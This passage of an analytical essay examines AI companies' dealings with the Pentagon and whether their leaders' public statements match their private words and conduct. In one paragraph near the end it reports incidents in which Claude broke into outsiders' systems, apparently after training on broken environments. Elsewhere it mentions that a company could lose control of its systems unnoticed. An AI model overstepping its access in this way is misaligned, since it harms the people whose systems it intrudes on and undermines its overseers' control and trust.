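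OpenAI has the better means of enforcement, because it runs the models itself and can see some of how they are used. In a memo that leaked in March, Amodei told his staff that the safety layer in OpenAI's deal was "safety theater". As a competitor, he had reason to say so, and his own company's restrictions on military use were purely contractual and it could not police them. But OpenAI's technical safeguards bring a legal risk. A supplier that can block a government user's request is more clearly able to "manipulate" its product, in the D.C. Circuit's sense, than one that cannot touch the product after delivery. If OpenAI enforced its limits against the Pentagon's wishes, it could face the same designation.

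Altman conceded that he had rushed the announcement and that it looked opportunistic. He later admitted that he had misjudged how distrustful the public was. That distrust matters because his argument asks people to rely on elected institutions to supervise military AI, and many of his critics did not trust those institutions to do it. He could answer them only by adding terms to the contract, which was Anthropic's approach.

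### Google, xAI and Meta

Google once had broader red lines than Anthropic. In 2018, after employees protested against its work on analysing drone footage, it pledged not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. It removed both pledges in February 2025. In a post explaining the change, Hassabis and James Manyika, a Google senior vice-president, wrote that countries were competing globally to lead in AI, that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments with democratic values should work together to protect people and support national security.

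This is a reason to help democratic armies, and perhaps to build weapons, but it does not explain why Google dropped its pledge on surveillance, which had ruled out only surveillance that broke accepted norms. Amodei told CBS that spying on one's own citizens does nothing to help a country catch up with its adversaries. Hassabis had also pledged in 2018 to take no part in developing lethal autonomous weapons. By April 2026 Google had agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for classified work, reportedly for any lawful purpose.

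Musk signed the same 2018 pledge. In February 2026 xAI accepted the "all lawful uses" standard for classified systems, so Hegseth could cite a supplier that had agreed to it while he was pressing Anthropic. Meta's policy once banned military use of its Llama models, but in November 2024 the company made an exception for American defence agencies and their contractors. Meta had less bargaining power than the others because anyone could download those models, and it could hardly stop an army from using them.

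In September 2025, Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli military intelligence unit after reports that the unit was storing surveillance data on Palestinians in Microsoft's cloud. Like Anthropic, Microsoft was refusing an elected government, but its refusal was safer because Israel had far less power over Microsoft than Washington has over Anthropic.

### A lawful programme of mass surveillance

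Suppose an agency wants a profile of each of 200 million American adults and buys their location records, browsing histories and political data. It needs no warrant because it bought the data. If a human analyst took two hours per profile, the work would take 400 million hours, or a year's labour from 200,000 people. If an AI model could write each profile for 50 cents, the programme would cost $100 million. AI would then have removed the expense that used to protect people, without any change in the law.

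Altman's principle gives no clear answer here. The president won an election, but Congress never voted for such a programme, and citizens cannot object at the next election to one they don't know about. A company that refuses protects Congress's chance to decide. OpenAI's amended terms would probably forbid the programme too, but a supplier that had accepted "all lawful uses" would have no contractual ground to refuse it.

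Amodei's refusal might not stop the programme, because the agency could buy another company's model. The refusal would do more good if it became public and pushed Congress to act, as he says he wants. If Congress then debated the programme openly and authorised it, with penalties for abuse and judges to supervise searches, Anthropic could still decline to take part. But it could no longer say that it was setting limits because Congress had not yet done so.

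### A defensive use in wartime

The D.C. Circuit's majority worried that a "critical defense system" relying on Claude might "fail to engage" when needed. If 20 missiles were going to reach a city within a minute, an officer who needed six seconds to approve each interception could approve only ten, while a fully autonomous system could attempt all 20. If Anthropic's terms forbade autonomous interception, thousands of people might die because there would be no time to ask the company for an exception.

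The reliability problem remains even when the use is defensive. If the same system ran all year, tracked 100,000 aircraft and mistook one in 10,000 for a missile, it would fire on ten aircraft that posed no threat. An elected official has the authority to accept that risk, but ordering the model's use would not make it more accurate. As a compromise, an officer could switch on autonomous firing only when an attack began. Amodei accepts partly autonomous weapons like those used in Ukraine, so Anthropic might accept this too, but this is not clear from his public statements.

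A company in this position has a much better case for refusing in peacetime than during an attack. If it refuses before the army has built its defences around the model, the government can buy or develop something else, whereas refusing later uses the army's dependence on the company to overrule the government. Anthropic mostly met this standard, since its two restrictions were in the contract from the beginning and it offered to keep supplying Claude until a competitor could take over. American and Israeli air strikes on Iran began hours after the ban, but Hegseth had chosen the deadline.

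If the Defense Production Act covers a company's refusal to lift its restrictions, the president could also overrule a supplier in an emergency by invoking the act publicly and defending the decision in court. That would be more accountable than the designation, which in effect labelled Anthropic a threat, or Hegseth's boycott, which tried to cut the company off from customers who had no part in the dispute.

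### What refusing cost

Amodei told CBS that the effect of the designation was "fairly small" and that "we will be fine". Anthropic later told Lin's court that the full sanctions could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Amodei was reassuring nervous customers, while Anthropic's lawyers had to prove harm. The statements also differed partly in scope, because the designation covered defence work, while the full sanctions included Hegseth's boycott, which threatened Anthropic's business with every company that also served the military. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the sanctions.

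Lin suspended the sanctions before her court on 26 March, so nobody knows how much they would have cost. The other designation stayed in force, though Anthropic's valuation still rose sharply. In April the appeals court declined to suspend that designation, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with the military during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

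Anthropic suffered a different kind of loss in June, when the administration restricted exports of its most advanced models. The company disabled two models for everyone, including Americans, for nearly three weeks. Whether or not the restrictions were revenge for the events of February, they show how exposed Anthropic is. The government can stop a company from selling to other customers, which may hurt it far more than losing the government's business.

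Government agencies bring in less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue, so losing all of them for the first half of 2026 would have cost the company at most about $163 million. Its reported growth implies revenue of about $11.6 billion in the second quarter, or $2.7 billion in three weeks. By this rough calculation, if disabling the two models reduced sales in those weeks by more than about 6%, the June restrictions cost Anthropic more than losing every agency for six months would have.

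A company deciding whether to refuse the government has to consider everything officials can do to it, including imposing export controls and deciding which models it may release. This is why Anthropic's prospectus warned investors about governments' attitudes towards the company, even though governments buy little from it. Anthropic could bear the risk of refusing partly because it had plenty of private customers and money for lawyers. A start-up with one large defence contract might have had to give in.

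Anthropic's technical lead also protected it. In April White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together on Mythos, and news reports said the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using the model. The government wanted Mythos too much to shun the company completely, but this dependence is also why a supplier's veto is worrying.

The effect on other companies is harder to judge. In October, 17 former security officials told the appeals court that the ruling would let any administration "punish any company that falls out of favor", according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. They feared that developers would stop setting limits the Pentagon might dislike. Varona (2026) reported in *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* that Anthropic made a similar argument for itself. Companies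 that see a rival punished have an obvious reason to accept "all lawful uses" without complaint.

OpenAI tightened its surveillance terms days after Anthropic's refusal, and employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in court. The Pentagon accepted from OpenAI a limit on purchased data much like one it had fought Anthropic over. The Pentagon may have objected less to the limit itself than to Anthropic claiming the right to set it, or to the company's public defiance. If so, a later supplier might win similar terms by negotiating quietly, but the public would then know less about what its government had agreed not to do.

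## How far stated reasons match private words and conduct

The Pentagon's public case against Anthropic is open to doubt partly because its author, Emil Michael, was privately telling Amodei that a new contract was close. A lawsuit, several leaks and a run of resignations also make it possible to compare the reasons AI company leaders give in public with their private words and their conduct.

### Four ways of falling short

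Leaders whose conduct doesn't match their words may have lied, deceived themselves, changed their minds, or been forced by circumstances to act differently. Each of these leaves different evidence, though critics often call them all hypocrisy.

| Failing | What the leader believed when he spoke | Evidence that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| Lying | The opposite of what he said | Private messages from the same weeks that contradict the public statement |
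| Self-deception | What he said, because it suited him | Reasons that keep changing while the conclusion stays the same, and little effort to find out whether he is wrong |
| Changing his mind | What he said, though he later believed something else | A new fact that came before the change, an open admission, and sometimes a new view that costs him something |
| Being overruled by circumstances | What he said, and he still believes it | A failed attempt, an obstacle he can name, and a return to the old course once the obstacle has gone |

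Self-deception is the hardest to detect, because a leader who has convinced himself of something says the same in private as in public. One sign is that his changes of mind nearly always help his company. If new evidence were equally likely to move an honest leader toward or away from his company's interests, five changes in a row would favor the company only about 3% of the time.

Altman has added a commercial arm to a nonprofit, dropped his request for licensing, accepted advertising and omitted from OpenAI's principles the promise to help a rival. Each change made OpenAI's business easier. In 2026 he also endorsed slower development, which does not make it easier. If each of the five changes were equally likely to be convenient or not, at least four would be convenient 19% of the time, so the pattern is only suggestive. A critic can also make it look stronger by choosing which changes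 to count. Competition, too, gives honest leaders reasons to make convenient changes.

Anthropic's abandoned promise to stop training even if its rivals did not is a good test case. *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, from the newsletter Tech Trenches, notes that Anthropic made the promise when it was worth about $4 billion, still had it at $183 billion in September 2025, and dropped it at $380 billion. Tech Trenches does not claim that the money caused the change, and thinks that nobody had to lie. Kaplan publicly cited rivals blazing ahead as an obstacle, so "overruled by circumstances" fits better than lying. If so, Anthropic would be expected to restore the promise once its rivals accept similar limits.

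### What Musk's lawsuit brought out

In September 2017 OpenAI's founders were negotiating over a for-profit company that could raise far more money than a charity. Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control", though he expected his control to shrink quickly. Sutskever replied on 20 September for himself and Brockman. He told Musk that the plan could leave him with absolute control of AGI, even though OpenAI existed partly to prevent an "AGI dictatorship". He also asked Altman why being chief executive mattered so much to him. "Your stated reasons have changed," he wrote, and wondered whether AGI was really Altman's main motive.

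Musk said he would stop funding them unless they either left to start their own company or committed to the nonprofit. Altman told him the next day that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. But in a private journal that November, Brockman wrote that he did not want to say they were committed to the nonprofit, because that would be "a lie" if they formed a for-profit company three months later.

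This entry is the closest thing to evidence of lying that the lawsuit uncovered, because Brockman wrote down his doubt within weeks of the assurances to a major donor. But he was worrying about a lie he might soon tell, and OpenAI created its commercial arm about 16 months later rather than three. Altman's message is harder to judge because he may have meant it in September and changed his mind when he saw what computing power would cost.

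The same record damages Musk's credibility too. OpenAI's lawyers presented evidence that he had agreed by 2018 that the company probably needed large investors in a for-profit arm, according to SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI, Dismissing Elon Musk's Case* (2026). His bid for control makes it hard to believe that he objected to profit itself, though he may have sincerely objected to a for-profit company that other people ran.

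At the trial in spring 2026, Musk's lawyers tried to show that Altman was habitually dishonest. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, had testified that Altman would say "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk* recounts that when a lawyer asked Altman whether he was honest, he replied "I believe so", then changed his answer to yes. In an earlier deposition, Sutskever had said that he gave some of OpenAI's directors a 52-page memo in 2023 accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying. Most of the memo's screenshots came from Murati, so her account and Sutskever's are not fully independent. Sutskever added that he had since learned how much first-hand knowledge matters.

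The case ended without a ruling on who had been honest. On 18 May an advisory jury of nine took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed his claims. The time limits were three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'* reports that Musk sought $150 billion, Altman's removal and the reversal of OpenAI's restructuring, and that he planned to appeal. A separate antitrust question was still open.

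Both sides claimed more than the verdict supports. Musk said there was "no question" that Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity, while OpenAI's lawyer said the finding confirmed that the suit was a hypocritical attack on a competitor. The jury decided only that Musk had sued too late. That weakens the idea that OpenAI hid its change of direction, because the jurors must have thought that Musk knew about it, or should have known, by about 2021.

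### What leaks and lawsuits leave out

If an honest executive writes 20,000 messages over several years and one in 200 sounds bad out of context, an opposing lawyer can quote 100 damaging messages, which is more than enough for a trial. OpenAI complained that Musk's lawyers had changed the meaning of Brockman's journal entries by quoting only parts of them. Readers can check only the passages that either side chose to file.

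Conversations leave no written record, and leaders who have seen a rival's messages come out in court will probably write fewer of their own. The lawsuit made the private papers of OpenAI's founders public, while outsiders have seen only a few of Amodei's messages to staff and hardly any of Hassabis's. If OpenAI's leaders look less honest than the others, that may be partly because the public has read more of their private writing.

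### Amodei's memo about OpenAI

Amodei wrote to Anthropic's staff on Slack at about the time OpenAI announced its Pentagon agreement, and The Information published the message in early March. He called OpenAI's safeguards mostly theatre and accused the company and the Pentagon of telling "straight up lies" about the dispute. He also said the administration disliked Anthropic because it had neither donated to Trump, as Brockman had, nor offered him "dictator-style praise", as Amodei said Altman had.

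Amodei apologised the day after the leak. He said he had written the message six days earlier, on a difficult day for the company, and that it did not reflect his "careful or considered views". He apologised for its tone but did not withdraw its claims one by one. Mowshowitz lists the apology under the heading "Apology Tour" in *AI #159*.

Weeks before the apology, Amodei had told Patel that he could speak to his staff without the defensiveness of speaking in public. That is compatible with the apology, because people can sincerely say things they haven't thought through. But the apology is weak evidence that he changed his mind. Anthropic was still negotiating with the Pentagon that week, so he needed to apologise whether or not he still believed what he had written.

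Some of Amodei's claims are better supported than others. Brockman did give money to Trump's super PAC. OpenAI tightened its contract within days, which fits Amodei's view that the first version was thin. The two courts later disagreed about whether the government had acted to punish Anthropic. Outsiders cannot test the charge of lying without the full contract.

In public that week, Amodei talked about principle and patriotism and did not mention his rivals' motives. This made him seem more generous toward them than he felt. Such tact is common, and it did not misrepresent why Anthropic had refused the Pentagon's terms.

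### Promises against performance

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including commitments to test models before release, protect model weights, label AI-made content and report what models can and cannot do. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani, 2025) turned these commitments into a detailed rubric and scored each company on what it had publicly disclosed.

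OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, while the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. The method's main weakness is that a company that guards its weights well but doesn't disclose how gets the same zero as one that leaves them exposed. Companies have a fair reason to withhold details that would help a thief, but they could still let an auditor confirm that the protections exist. The promises were also vague, so the researchers had to decide what would count as keeping them.

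OpenAI's first place is compatible with the testimony about its chief executive, because a company can publish a great deal about its models while its leader tells colleagues different things.

The Future of Life Institute's safety index measures how good a company's practices are, not whether it keeps its promises. For the December 2025 edition, eight outside experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators, using public documents and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. Meta, xAI and three Chinese companies got a D or slightly lower. No company scored above a D on existential safety, which covers whether a company has a credible plan for controlling AI that surpasses people. Anthropic stayed first in the summer 2026 edition.

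The institute is not a neutral grader, since it organised the 2023 letter that called for a pause and campaigns against building superintelligence. Musk gave it $10 million in 2015, but this has not helped the grades of his company, xAI. Companies that answer the questionnaire also give the graders more to credit. However, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, the top-ranked company, agrees with the graders on the point where the grades are lowest. He wrote in September that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and is "not clearly on track" to have one.

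A single promise can be easier to judge than a whole company. xAI published a draft safety framework in February 2025, missed its own May deadline for the final version and published it in August. Anthropic, which often cites its openness to outside testing, reportedly did not give Britain's AI Security Institute access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. A government spokesperson said the company and the institute continued to work closely together, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*.

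### Three people who left Anthropic

Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026. Briefly's *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter* quotes his letter, in which he wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions" and that staff constantly faced pressure to set aside what matters most. He also warned that the world was in peril from a series of connected crises, though Gizmodo complained that he mostly did not name them. Anthropic told CNN that it was grateful for his work and that he had not been its head of safety. Sharma described no decision that a reader could check, so his letter is evidence of little beyond how the company felt to him.

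Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August and explained why two weeks later in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026). He argues that competition makes every frontier company spend too little on safety, because falling behind is too damaging. He thinks Anthropic has avoided an incident as severe as the attack on Hugging Face partly through luck. He also warns that a company could lose control of its systems without the public ever knowing. Benton was about to join METR, which benefits if people want more outside scrutiny, but he took the job because he held these views.

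Coxon, who resigned later, in September, made the most widely read complaint. His post had more than 100 million views within days, compared with about one million for Sharma's and 6.1 million for Jan Leike's when he left OpenAI over safety in 2024. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, warns against treating those numbers as evidence that the claims are true. People often believe a claim because they hear it repeatedly, and anger about data centres had already made the audience receptive.

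Coxon's allegation was narrower than many of his readers assumed. He thought the safety work was inadequate to the pressure, and that companies should not be making this decision by themselves. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that he did not call the work fake. He said many of OpenAI's staff had not absorbed how much was at stake, whereas Anthropic's understood the danger and raced anyway because they expected someone less careful to win otherwise. He called that a "hubristic gamble", according to The Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'*.

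He also told Axios, for *Scoop* (2026), that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, though he worried about what competitive pressure would do later. He left after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested, so he had no financial reason to exaggerate Anthropic's power. He still held shares in OpenAI but criticised it just as sharply.

Two colleagues who stayed at Anthropic publicly backed parts of his account. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, though he said current models pose little risk. Samuel Marks, who leads a team on overseeing models, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. These people have worked together and heard the same arguments,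 so their agreement is good evidence of what Anthropic's researchers believe but much weaker evidence of how likely disaster is. In a broader 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers, the typical estimate of the chance of extinction or something similarly severe was 5%.

Anthropic replied that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about unprecedented risks. It said its scaling policy set out when it would slow development, but didn't mention that most of those delays now depended on what rivals did. Coxon's complaint is consistent with Anthropic's claim about its safeguards, since he thought the whole industry's were too weak. Neither company had responded immediately (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’*, 2026). On 9 September, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, including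 independent assessments and incident reports (Singh, *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*, 2026).

Amodei's call for slower development, published within days of Coxon's post, conceded much of Coxon's argument. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) concluded that Amodei had repeated Coxon's diagnosis point by point and differed only on the remedy, because the only step Anthropic would take alone was to let outsiders watch. That conclusion was fair in September. By the end of November, Anthropic had also delayed a model on its own, though only for six weeks.

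### One leader before several audiences

Coxon said that many executives choose measured words for the press and express more fear in private. Amodei has discussed catastrophe with enough different audiences that the claim can be tested in his case.

| Audience | What he or his company said about the danger | What received most attention |
|---|---|---|
| The Senate, July 2023 | Very powerful AI without safeguards might threaten humanity as a whole | Help with biological weapons, perhaps within two to three years |
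| Interviewers, 2023 and 2025 | A 10 to 25% chance of catastrophe, and later 25% | The size of the number |
| Readers of his essays, 2026 | The risks are serious, but good choices can make them very small | What builders and governments should do |
| Investors, October 2026 | AI could bring catastrophic or existential risks | Ordinary business risks, with no probability for the worst ones |
| Staff | No leaked figure; colleagues describe senior people as more worried | Money, rivals and the Pentagon, in the messages that leaked |

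Most of the differences are in emphasis. He told the senators about a threat to all of humanity, then spent most of his time on another that they could legislate against. He has not told any of these audiences that the danger is negligible.

An investor and a podcast listener would still come away with very different impressions. The odds of 25% and the risks that can become "very small" are hard to put together, because one is a forecast and the other depends on people choosing well. Suppose, with invented figures, that good choices bring the risk down to 2% and bad ones leave it at 50%. If p is the chance of good choices, a total risk of 25% means that

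2p + 50(1 − p) = 25,

which makes p about 52%. On those figures, Amodei would think it nearly as likely as not that people will choose badly. He has not put it that way to investors or in his essays.

The tone of his January 2026 essay hides some of his agreement with the people he criticised in it, who discuss AI risk in language that reminded him of religion or science fiction. He gives catastrophe a one-in-four chance, so he agrees with most of them that it could well happen, but disagrees about how to talk about it and what to do. Mowshowitz objected that this criticism discourages readers from taking the danger too seriously or speaking of it too plainly.

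Anthropic's letter to Congress and Amodei's September essay give different causes for incidents in which Claude broke into outsiders' systems. In the letter, Anthropic said the incidents were the result of a misconfiguration "rather than evidence of misaligned goals". It later walked the letter back, according to a list of complaints by Nathan Calvin that Mowshowitz reprints. Amodei wrote in his essay that the incidents came partly from Anthropic's failure to filter out broken training environments, and he cited them as a reason to slow down. Both explanations can be partly true, because a faulty test may have given the model its opportunity and faulty training may have led the model to take it. But legislators who read only the letter would have thought the problem lay in the test alone, which was the more comfortable explanation for the company.

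### Why the leaders probably mean it

The evidence suggests that the leaders are no calmer in private than in public, which counts against the idea that their warnings are marketing. In 2017 OpenAI's founders used the fear of an AI dictatorship against one another in emails they had no reason to expect anyone else to read. Coxon and Marks both describe senior people at Anthropic as more worried than the company's public tone suggests, and Coxon did so just after accusing those people of gambling with everyone's lives.

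The fear of AI also predates the money in it. Altman and Musk discussed the danger in 2015, before OpenAI existed. Amodei was working on AI's risks by 2016, and Benton says that Hubinger spent almost a decade on these problems, starting long before language models made anyone rich. Leaders who wanted only to make their products sound powerful could have talked just about curing diseases. By talking about extinction, they have invited laws, lawsuits and staff departures.

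This is good evidence that the leaders' fear is sincere, but weaker evidence that they sincerely concluded they should be the ones to build AI. Someone can be frightened and still believe too readily that his own company is the safest one to build it, particularly when that belief has made him a billionaire. Coxon noticed a version of this at Anthropic, where he said there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China that helped to justify pressing on.

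### Why it may make little difference

Suppose one leader thinks AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if his company leads and 12% if a rival does. A second leader thinks the danger is nonsense and wants to get rich. Both will build as fast as they can. Stanciuc calls the position of sincere leaders a trap rather than hypocrisy.

OpenAI's conduct in the late summer of 2026 shows how little the belief can change what a company does. On 28 August it started training a model much more powerful than any it had released. Within two weeks Pachocki, its chief scientist, said, probably sincerely, that a race to self-improving AI was risky and that he favoured slowing down.

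Sincerity can also make a leader harder to stop. A leader who cares only about profit will drop a project when it stops making money, but one who believes humanity is safer if his company is ahead has a reason to continue at a loss. He may also feel justified in taking a dictator's money or telling legislators only the reassuring part of an explanation.

The two leaders would act differently in smaller decisions, where caution would set the company back without threatening its survival. The frightened one might hold back a model for six weeks, or ask for more tests when the first results look odd. The cynic would do so only if he expected to be caught otherwise. Outsiders cannot see many of these decisions, so sincerity matters most where the public is least able to check it. Benton believed his colleagues were sincere, and he left to work for an organisation that does such checking.
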